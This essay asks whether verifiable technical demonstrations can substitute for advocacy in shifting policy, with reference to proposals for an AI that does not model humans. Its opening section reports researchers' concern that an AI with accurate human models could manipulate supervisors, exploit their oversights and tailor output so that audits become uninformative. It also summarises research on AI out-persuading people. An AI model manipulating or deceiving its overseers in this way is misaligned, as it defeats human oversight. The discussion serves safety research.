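# Technical demonstrations as a substitute for persuasion in shifting policy

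## Why a human-blind AI raises the question

A technical demonstration is a result or event that others can observe or check for themselves. Governments have sometimes changed course soon after one. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit in 1957, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. New laws, agencies or treaties followed each within a few years. One explanation is that officials saw the result and had to respond. A rival explanation is that policy changed because people explained the result, presented it as a particular kind of problem and pushed for a particular response.

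The question also matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers have proposed building a human-blind AI, a system that does science and engineering but has no model of human minds or behaviour. Such a system might design a drug or prove a theorem, but it could not work out what a finance minister is worried about. If technical results change what institutions do only when advocates argue for them, people will have to do all of the advocacy, and the value of a human-blind AI depends on how much advocacy is needed.

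### Building an AI without models of people

The case for the design comes mainly from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They use "human models" to mean whatever a system has learned about human preferences, approval or thinking, usually because its developers were trying to teach it what people want. Their main worry is that a system with an accurate model of people would need little change to start manipulating them. An accurate model makes it easier to predict which mistakes a supervisor will make and which loopholes she will overlook. It also makes her audit less informative, because the system can fit its output to her judgement. Ordinary bugs are another concern. If engineers accidentally reverse the sign of a system's objective, the result is much worse when the objective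 concerns human happiness than when it concerns puzzles.

Two years later Garrabrant gave what he had come to think was a stronger reason, in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. He thought inspectors who look inside a system might one day learn to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but he had almost no hope that they would learn to tell honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning about people. His argument therefore favors ruling out reasoning about people altogether.

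Nobody expects the AI to be completely blind to humans. A city's transit design contains a lot of information about the people who will ride it, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them.

They also doubted that anyone would know what to do with such a system. Developers who let a system model people can use human preferences to tell it which behaviour is useful. Otherwise, a person or another system that does not model people must specify each useful task precisely, without referring to people. Even if researchers completely solved theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, it would still be unclear how to get from there to a better future. Giving everyone, or a few people, access to a superintelligent system that does not encode their values "does not obviously produce a future where those values are realised". Part of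 this doubt is that people may use the system foolishly. The rest is that a proof has no effect on the world until some institution acts on it.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, was more hopeful in 2020. He described a design called STEM AI, which would learn only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use tools that inspect a model's internals to make sure it wasn't computing anything about the outside world. He granted that this restriction might severely limit the system's usefulness. But he thought the economic gains from solving purely technical problems, such as protein folding (working out a protein's three-dimensional shape) and nanotechnology, could easily exceed those from any other form of advanced AI, and could include cures for major illnesses. The developers might also gain a large enough lead to invest heavily in making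 later, more general systems safe. He also worried that the same technology could speed up unsafe AI.

Technical demonstrations are a decent substitute for persuasion for some goals. Hospitals will buy a drug that works without anyone having to persuade a parliament to want it. Demonstrations are a much weaker substitute when the goal is to get governments to restrain a dangerous technology, because the benefit comes only after officials have agreed to give something up.

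Shah disagreed with Garrabrant mostly about the odds. He accepted that a machine can do superhuman science without modelling people, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. But he would have bet against getting good scientific reasoning in general that way, since learning to reason from humans is much easier. In his written summary of the conversation, he called it much less likely that there is a plausible path to success with very little human modelling, and he wanted the effort to go into human oversight of AI reasoning instead. Garrabrant put a small but "non-negligible" probability on human-blind systems being enough to save the world, and thought this justified work on a neglected option. Asked for a plausible story of how it would go, he said he couldn't give one in terms of physics as it exists today.

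The exchange most relevant to policy began with a remark from the audience. Ben Pace suggested that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have used them to strategic advantage in any number of ways. Shah thought this would be hard "unless you're already a big power in the world". Another participant, Joe Collman, pointed out that even taking over the world would leave the AI safety problem unsolved. Nobody worked through the example, and a thought experiment isn't evidence, but it does show the difficulty of having a bomb and no standing, since a lone inventor would need someone with an army to believe him and care.

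An alternative to a human-blind AI is one that is very good at talking to politicians. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, reports that senior figures in AI have suggested this. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that if good arguments are enough to persuade world leaders, people can present those arguments now. If it takes far more than good arguments, they argue, the AI would need to simulate in detail how people react and steer them to a conclusion they would otherwise resist, and a system that can do that is general enough to be dangerous whatever its official job. They add that, in their experience, people in Washington have been repeatedly and surprisingly receptive to frank conversation, but this is two advocates' testimony about getting a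 hearing and doesn't show that such conversations lead to legislation.

Yudkowsky and Soares also criticize the human-blind alternative. They consider an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs, which an automatic checker then verifies, and ask what it could prove that would stop the next developer from building something catastrophic. Some people reply that a worldwide regime could forbid every other kind of AI, but then the ban would prevent the catastrophe without any help from the prover. This argument seems right about proofs but is less convincing about devices, since a cheap substitute for a dangerous product, or a sensor that detects cheating, can change what governments are able to agree on. Yudkowsky and Soares would object, though, that people could not reliably tell whether a radically new blueprint was safe to build.

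### What the design gives up

AI already has the persuasive power that a human-blind AI would forgo. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), online participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. In a separate experiment, the AI increased real-money donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

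Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and typing speed, it only tied with the debaters, whom they had coached in the meantime. Opinions moved further in conversations that contained a larger number of checkable claims, and the number of accurate claims predicted the shift less well.

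That helps a human-blind AI little, if at all, even though such an AI could presumably produce facts endlessly. The claims that moved people bore on a policy dispute, and picking those out takes some grasp of what people disagree about and why.

The headline figures overstate the loss, though. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Many laws take longer than those 5 to 10 months to pass. The participants were also volunteers for paid online surveys who talked with strangers for a median of 14 minutes, whereas a minister has advisers, answers to a party and works within a budget.

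### Where demonstration ends and persuasion begins

Persuasion is communication designed to change what particular people believe or do. A demonstration is the result or event itself, not an argument about it. Real cases mix the two. A case is more like a demonstration if a hostile observer could check it without trusting whoever produced it, and more like persuasion if someone chose its content or form with a particular audience in mind.

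A proof that a computer can verify line by line is a demonstration, because it passes the checking test and nobody tailored it to anyone. A press release that announces a breakthrough but withholds the data is only persuasion. Accuracy alone does not make something a demonstration. In the charity experiment, the researchers told the AI to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Even if all those facts were accurate, the conversation was not a demonstration, because the AI was presenting them to get the listener to donate.

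Staged events should be split into demonstration and persuasion rather than classified as one or the other. When a government tests a weapon in front of invited foreign generals, the explosion is a demonstration, while the guest list and the date are persuasion. When a laboratory runs an AI system through a test it picked because the outcome would alarm legislators, the score is checkable, but the choice of test is advocacy. An industrial accident, by contrast, is a demonstration that nobody intended. A human-blind AI could supply the explosion or the score, but it could not draw up the guest list.

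### How attention becomes policy

Political scientists have a standard vocabulary for what happens after an event catches the eye of officials. It comes from John Kingdon's 1984 study of the US federal government, which scholars have since applied to at least 65 countries, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) report in *Multiple streams analysis*. Kingdon rejected the tidy sequence in which officials spot a problem, civil servants draft the options and a politician picks the best one. He described three streams that run side by side and largely independently:

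- In the problem stream, some condition gets officials' attention and they come to see it as something government ought to fix. Few conditions manage this.
- In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and interest-group analysts work over proposals, often for years, until the proposals look technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who matter.
- In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and organised interests make policymakers willing to act, or unwilling.

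Major change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, an available policy and political will coincide. Most windows close before anybody uses them. Policy entrepreneurs use the rest. They put time and reputation into a favoured proposal, keep it ready, and attach it to a suitable problem when one comes along.

Kingdon's account suggests that a result rarely moves governments by itself. He objected to the notion of an idea whose time has come, "an irresistible movement" that pushes everything aside, because it hides the conditions that have to hold first. He also thought that officials may keep attending to a problem only once they know a solution exists, so an alarming discovery without a remedy will probably fade from their attention. The same facts can also support several definitions of a problem. Over five decades, people have treated tobacco as a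 source of jobs and tax revenue, as a legal product that harms those who freely choose it, and as an epidemic. Medical evidence alone doesn't settle whether smoking is a private vice or an epidemic, and the two call for quite different laws.

The scheme is loose. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether the metaphor can lead to precise causal claims, and few of the several hundred studies that use it stay close to Kingdon's original concepts. The scheme is more useful for checking what a result still lacks than for predicting what will happen to it.

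Kingdon's account gives a role to focusing events, which are sudden events that draw the attention of the public and officials to a problem at about the same time. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, so events do have some effect of their own. What followed varied with the type of event and with how the groups around the issue were organised. Groups that mobilised often tried to expand the issue or contain it. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, takes Birkland's finding to mean that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows. The chance that they do depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised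 groups are ready to act. A proof or a protein structure lacks the visible damage of a disaster, so it probably needs organised interpreters even more than a disaster does.

Reaching the agenda doesn't guarantee adoption, either. Signé reviews later work that distinguishes the window in which a proposal forms from the decision window that follows, when vetoes and party numbers matter. He also describes "transcoding", Valin and Huitema's (2023) term for how experts on European water policy went back and forth between technical advice and political practicalities until they had advice that politicians could adopt. Adapting advice in this way consists almost entirely of modelling people.

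Kingdon and Birkland mostly pick up the story once everyone agrees that something has happened. An earthquake needs no referee. A technical result has further to go, and it can stall at any of six stages, which need not come in this order (a remedy may exist years before anyone notices the problem):

1. Officials have to believe the result. They need grounds for thinking that nobody faked it, rigged the test or fooled themselves.
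2. Officials, or advisers they trust, have to understand it well enough to see what it implies.
3. Somebody has to read it as a problem, and as one that belongs to government.
4. Somebody has to match the problem with a remedy that is feasible and that voters or industries will tolerate. A human-blind AI might invent the remedy, but it could not judge the tolerance.
5. Where the remedy is a rule or a treaty, the parties need a way to check that the others are keeping it. Better instruments help here, and instruments are the sort of thing a human-blind AI might design.
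6. People with authority have to act, and what they do may be hasty, or aimed at the wrong target.

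## How blind tests and competitions make officials believe a result

Officials can rarely check a technical result. A minister can't rerun a protein prediction or search a cipher for flaws, and whoever brings her the result usually stands to gain from it. She can rely on the inventor's reputation or ask a scientist she trusts. She can also ask how the inventor got the result, because some procedures make cheating and self-deception so difficult that the inventor's character hardly matters. One is blind assessment, in which the contestants don't know the answers or the judges don't know whose entry they are scoring.

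### Predicting proteins that nobody has published

Structural biologists have run a blind test called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of small units (residues) that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can find the shape by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but this sometimes takes years. Predictors try to compute it from the order of the residues alone. If they test their programs on proteins whose shapes they already know, they can easily tune a program until it gives the right answers, without meaning to.

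CASP avoids this by using structures that laboratories have worked out, or are about to, but have not made public. Laboratories volunteer these structures, and for the 2020 round they could do so through a web form, by email, or by ticking a box when depositing a structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. According to the notice for that round, *Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction*, the organisers posted the sequences online from May to August and collected predictions until mid-September. They compared the predictions with the experimental structures as these came in. Independent assessors, who saw group numbers instead of names, judged each category. About 100 research groups took part, and Kryshtafovych (2020), in *CASP14 data and statistics*, counted more than 80 target proteins and 67,000 submitted models.

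The main score is GDT_TS, which stands for "global distance test, total score" and runs from 0 to 100. Software lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and counts how many residues land close to where they belong:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8)/4

Here Pd is the percentage of residues placed within d ångströms of their true position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms in a protein sit one or two ångströms apart. Suppose a model puts 60% of its residues within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 92% within 4 and 98% within 8. Its score is (60 + 80 + 92 + 98)/4 = 82.5. A residue within 1 ångström counts in all four percentages, so it gets full credit. One that is between 1 and 2 ångströms off gets three quarters, between 2 and 4 a half, and between 4 and 8 a quarter. A residue further out gets nothing, however far off it is, so a misplaced loose end of the chain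 can't ruin the score of an otherwise good model.

Somebody had to choose those four distances, and a different choice can change the winner. CASP also uses a stricter version, GDT_HA, which averages the percentages at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. With invented figures for two models:

| | 0.5 Å | 1 Å | 2 Å | 4 Å | 8 Å | GDT_TS | GDT_HA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 80 | 92 | 98 | 82.5 | 68.0 |
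| Model B | 20 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 84.5 | 64.5 |

Model B scores higher on the usual measure because nearly all of its structure is roughly right, but more of Model A's structure is exactly right, so it scores higher on the strict measure. Which model is better depends on what a biologist wants the structure for.

Ranking whole groups takes more choices. The procedure in CASP's *TS Analysis* turns each raw score into a z-score, which is how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average for that protein. It drops very bad models, recalculates the z-scores, raises any below a floor (either −2 or 0) to that floor, and adds them up. With the floor at 0, a very bad model doesn't lower a group's total, so groups can take risks on hard proteins. Readers can also switch the ranking from GDT_TS to a formula that the assessors devised.

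None of this affected who came first in 2020. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4, and the field treats a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, called the results a solution to the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins. AlphaFold also attaches confidence estimates to each structure, but GDT_TS does not depend on them.

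AlphaFold won by such a large margin that some people wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, asked for a prediction of a membrane protein whose structure nobody knew, so DeepMind couldn't have looked it up. His laboratory had failed to solve it in about ten years. Using AlphaFold's model, his team interpreted its old X-ray data in about half an hour.

Scientific institutions acted quickly. In July 2021 the European Bioinformatics Institute, part of an intergovernmental research organisation, joined DeepMind in opening a free database of around 350,000 predicted structures, and a year later it held more than 200 million. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But these institutions were easy to convince because they already wanted protein structures, a wrong prediction would waste only a few weeks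 of a laboratory's work, and no industry stood to lose much. DeepMind also promoted the result, announcing "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology" on the day it came out. CASP made the announcement believable, and biologists had kept CASP running for 26 years, by 2020 with funding from the US National Institutes of Health.

### A competition to fill a vacancy

Nobody is obliged to act on CASP's rankings, but in the late 1990s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the federal government, ran a competition whose winner it had committed to proposing as a federal standard. NIST needed a new cipher, a method for scrambling data so that only someone with the key can read it. The existing standard, DES, dated from 1977, and its keys were so short that by 1998 a campaign group had built a machine that could find one in under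 three days. Many cryptographers also distrusted DES because the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had helped design it and nobody had explained some of the design choices.

NIST therefore ran the whole competition in public. In 1997 it invited designs from anyone in any country, on condition that they published the design and gave up royalties if it won. In 1998 it accepted 15 candidates and asked cryptographers to help analyse them (NIST, 2001). The entrants were among the keenest analysts, since breaking a rival's cipher improved their own chances. Several of them found an attack on MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the field to five finalists in 1999 (MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish), accepted further analysis until May 2000, and on 2 October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers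 Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

The competition wasn't strictly blind, since everybody knew who had designed each cipher. The safeguard was that hostile experts could see everything and had two years to look for attacks. It was probably the best safeguard available, because there is no answer key for a cipher's security as there is for the protein structures predicted in CASP. Analysts can only report that they looked for an attack and failed to find one. By the end they had found no practical attack on any finalist. According to NIST's slides on the selection, all five appeared secure enough, so NIST staff chose the one they judged to have the best overall combination of security, speed, efficiency and flexibility. The losers mostly accepted the decision, and Rijndael had already been well ahead in an informal poll at the last conference before it.

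The winning cipher still needed a 90-day comment period and the approval of the Secretary of Commerce, according to Route Fifty's *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard* (2000). NIST published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) on 26 November 2001, almost fourteen months after announcing the winner. NIST had meant it for sensitive but unclassified information, but in 2003 the US government also allowed it for secret and top secret material. Daemen and Rijmen didn't have to lobby anyone in Washington to get it adopted, because NIST had already decided that the government needed a cipher and would take the best one.

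The competition seems to have earned more trust than NIST's reputation alone could have. NIST later published Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers, without a competition. Cryptographers soon pointed out that whoever chose its constants might have a back door. After leaked documents in 2013 suggested that the National Security Agency had one, NIST told people to stop using the standard and then withdrew it.

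### Harrison's watch

Sponsors don't always pay as smoothly as NIST did. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000, a fortune at the time, for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. It appointed commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, to judge the attempts. One solution was a clock that kept the time of the home port. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so the difference between home time and local time gives the longitude, and half a degree corresponds to two minutes. It was hard to build a clock that would stay within two minutes after weeks of damp, rolling and changes of temperature.

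John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, spent decades on the problem of finding longitude at sea. His fourth sea clock, which looks like a large pocket watch, went to Jamaica in 1761 and was about five seconds out on arrival, after correcting for its usual daily drift. The Board of Longitude suspected luck and asked for another trial. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, the watch was 39 seconds out after 47 days, an error of less than ten nautical miles and about a third of what the rules allowed.

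The Board still withheld the full reward. An act of 1765 offered Harrison half the money if he explained how the watch worked, and the other half once other makers could produce watches as good. He explained it, but the dispute over the second half lasted for years. In 1773, after George III had tested a later watch himself and taken Harrison's side, Parliament voted Harrison, then 80, a further £8,750. The Board never awarded the official prize to anybody.

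The Board had a reasonable objection to Harrison's watch. The 1714 act wanted a method that was practicable and useful at sea, and the trials had measured the error of a single watch that took six years to make. They did not show whether Britain could produce hundreds of them. Snobbery may also have played a part, and Nevil Maskelyne, who joined the Board in 1765 as Astronomer Royal, favoured a rival method that used the Moon's position among the stars. Larcum Kendall, another watchmaker, did copy the design successfully, and James Cook took the copy on his second voyage to the Pacific. The act set a numerical limit of half a degree for the error but gave no measure of usefulness, so Harrison's opponents could keep disputing whether his watch qualified. The king and Harrison's friends in Parliament eventually settled the matter.

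### A crash staged for television

In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), which ran most of the country's nuclear power stations, was struggling to convince the public that it could move spent fuel safely by rail. The fuel travelled in heavy steel flasks, and campaigners' warnings of accidents worried people living near the lines. Calculations and tests had made engineers confident in the flasks, but few outsiders read the results. On 17 July the CEGB invited camera crews to a test track near Melton Mowbray and drove an unmanned train into a flask at 100 miles an hour. Garside reports in *Operation Smash Hit!*, written for the National Railway Museum, that the train weighed 239 tons and that the flask lay at an angle meant to represent the worst case. The impact wrecked the locomotive, but the flask lost only 0.29 of its 100 pounds of internal pressure.

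According to Collins and Pinch (2002) in *Crash!*, the CEGB's chairman, Walter Marshall, told the cameras straight after the demonstration that the public had refused to take the experts' word and wanted to "see you actually do it", and that the CEGB had now done it. He thought that nothing would convince anyone who was still unconvinced. Some members of the House of Lords were less impressed. Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, reports that Lord Dunleath asked whether it was sensible to spend £1.6 million on the demonstration during high unemployment, and the government said it was.

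Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, argued in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988) that the crash was a display of virtuosity rather than an experiment. The people running an experiment don't know what will happen. Results at the edge of knowledge are often ambiguous, and the few specialists able to judge them tend to argue about whether the work was done properly. In a display of virtuosity, people perform something they have already mastered, in conditions they have arranged so that it will go right. A chemistry lecturer who turns a solution blue in front of first-year students is giving a display, and nobody would revise chemistry if the solution stayed colourless.

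The flask crash fits the second description well. CEGB's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), the handout for the day, says the board arranged it "to demonstrate its confidence" in the transport of spent fuel, as the final part of a four-year programme costing £4 million. The programme had included over a hundred tests on models, components and a full-sized flask dropped from a height, so by July the engineers would have been very surprised if the flask had burst.

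Collins objected to what viewers inferred from the crash, and did not claim that the flasks were unsafe. The crash showed only that one flask had survived one collision. To conclude that nuclear trains were safe, a viewer also had to accept that the flask was typical and that real accidents would be no worse, which are questions for specialists. Greenpeace disputed the second point, arguing that the CEGB had set up a gentler impact than a real railway could produce. Television viewers missed this argument because they thought they were seeing the evidence for themselves.

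Still, the display may have worked. John Baker, who was on the CEGB's board, later said that they never heard of any more problems with fuel transport. His testimony is weak evidence because he had authorised the spending, but Garside also reports that the critics mostly went quiet. Tso, Vince and Young noted in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (2007) that the media were still replaying the footage two decades later. Far fewer people remember the hundred or so tests that actually led engineers to trust the flask.

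Collins and Pinch compare it with a televised crash from the same year that was much closer to a real experiment. In December 1984 the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA flew a remotely controlled Boeing 720 into the California desert to test a fuel additive meant to prevent fireballs. The aircraft came down at the wrong angle and burned for over an hour. Most viewers concluded that the additive was useless. Its defenders replied that the crash had departed too far from the plan to prove much, and that ordinary fuel would have burned worse. The rehearsed demonstration was therefore more persuasive than the real test, which suggests that an honest experiment is not always enough to persuade people.

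### Two scores for one model

A recent dispute over an AI test was also about the choice of conditions, though nobody was accused of hiding them. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests to compare AI with people. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, which the foundation set by testing about 500 members of the public. The foundation keeps the games in its main test set private, so developers can't train models on them directly, but 25 demonstration games are public.

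A language model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and decides what it remembers between them. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately plain and treats every company's model alike. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. OpenAI had noticed that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long, so its model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead of deleting it, the model's score on the demonstration games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

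ARC Prize then ran OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways and published everything at launch in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness that uses the memory features OpenAI built for its models. The better run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with the reasoning setting turned off.

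OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark at 99.9%. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and had warned when it released the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how many reports, including its own, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still an enormous jump. TNW also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that scores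 routinely shift in the last hours before a launch.

Both scores are valid. ARC Prize thinks a general intelligence should manage with a plain interface and decide for itself what to write down, and that only a common harness allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI thinks a test should use a model the way its customers do. An official ranking suppliers would want the standard score, while one worried about misuse should probably look at the higher figure, since any developer can switch on the same memory features. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took a competitor's model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level, so a low score on a plain harness may be a poor guide to what others can get the model to do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with the harness used, but readers still have to work out which figure answers their question.

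### What the test leaves for people to do

In a blind test, the advocate doesn't have to vouch for the contestant. DeepMind entered CASP as a group number, so its predictions would have been judged the same way if the entrant had been unknown, unlikeable or unable to speak. An AI could enter on the same terms. This helps a lot because the easiest way to dismiss an unwelcome result is to allege fraud or wishful thinking.

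People still have to choose the question, choose the metric and persuade a sponsor to pay for the test, none of which a human-blind AI could do. Choosing the question takes judgement about what will matter to somebody. CASP's headline test covered single proteins, although most proteins work in combination with others. The choice of metric can decide which model wins, as the sums for Models A and B show. The sponsor has to be one that people will accept, and preferably one that has promised to act on the answer.

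The test also has to be agreed on early. Biologists set up CASP long before they had a program that could pass it, and NIST published the rules for the AES competition before it had seen any candidate ciphers. An AI developer who presents an alarming result without an agreed test would have to defend the test and the result together, to opponents who already know the outcome. Both CASP and AES also served communities that wanted an answer, whereas a government considering limits on a profitable technology will hear from companies that would rather not have one, and those companies will have their own views on which metric to use.

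## Whether non-experts can understand machine-generated results

CASP and the cipher competition gave officials grounds to believe results they couldn't check. But a minister may accept that a machine has proved a theorem and still not know whether the theorem matters to her department, or whether the press release describes it correctly. A result is legible to the extent that a person without specialist training can understand what it means and why she should trust it. Legibility has little to do with how hard the result was to produce.

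### Four kinds of machine output

The table sorts machine outputs by what an official could rely on if she can't follow the science.

| Output | What she can rely on | What she still needs a specialist for |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that software has checked | A checking program that anyone can rerun | Whether the theorem is the one announced, and whether it matters |
| A prediction that an experiment has tested | The match between prediction and measurement | Whether the tested cases resemble the ones she cares about |
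| A device that works | What she can watch it do | Whether it is safe, and whether it will work elsewhere |
| An argument that only specialists can assess | The specialists' reputations, and whether they agree | Nearly everything |

Devices are the easiest results for non-experts to understand. People could see that Harrison's watch was off by 39 seconds without knowing any astronomy. But a trial shows only how the device behaved that day, as with the flask in the train crash.

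Converting an output into another form can also change who can check it. Only specialists can assess a written proof, but once somebody turns it into code, a computer can check it. AI companies have been doing a lot of this in 2026.

### What a proof checker checks

Mathematicians first had to decide whether to trust a computer's work in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken reduced all possible maps to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which a computer checked in more than a thousand hours. Many mathematicians were unhappy, because nobody could check the computer's part by hand and few people wanted to read the rest, which ran to hundreds of pages. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, working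 with Benjamin Werner, finished a version that covered the whole argument, including the computer's part, in a proof assistant called Coq, so a sceptic then had to doubt either Coq or the wording of the theorem.

Lean, the proof assistant that most AI companies now use, works in much the same way. A user writes a statement in Lean's formal language and supplies a proof, which may come from a person, a search program or an AI. Lean converts the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. Because every proof has to pass the kernel, bugs elsewhere in Lean can't let a false proof through. However, a user can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, so readers need to look for both. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's ten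 Lean proofs of August 2026 contained no "sorry".

Lean's kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. For instance, Lean's counting numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 and will accept a proof that a − b is never less than zero, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the statement and confirm that it matches the announcement. Lean's own AI benchmark similarly has organisers review each new problem and software check the solutions, according to Lean.

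The division worked well for the largest proof so far. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it ran to 17 million lines. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

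1. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one checker took about 28 minutes to check the proof and another just over three. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Nobody could read the whole proof in a lifetime, but a number theorist can read the claim in a minute, because Mathlib had already defined every term in the hypothesis and its statement is only about one line long.

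People can be certain that the proof is correct without understanding it. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet follow all of the mathematics, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, won't consider paying until the proof has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

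On 26 October OpenAI announced a more contentious result in physics, a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that the equations behind much of particle physics have a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. When the committee released the Lean code, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proves only weak existence, which is less than OpenAI had implied. OpenAI had described its result as part of the official prize problem, whose text excludes "weak existence" unless the prover also establishes certain further properties.

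Woit is a fierce critic of hype in physics, and the committee stood by the result. But he claims only that an English sentence in a press release doesn't match a formal one, which no kernel can check. He doesn't claim that the code contains a logical error. An official who had read only the press release could not have spotted the difference.

A machine-generated paper and its code may not match. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then found that the proof in the Lean code did not correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

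### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model, with claimed results on 372 open problems or families of problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 127 of the 372 (34%) came with Lean proofs. By late November Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42% of the main results. OpenAI had promised to add Lean proofs over time, which may explain the increase, but the two figures may also count different things.

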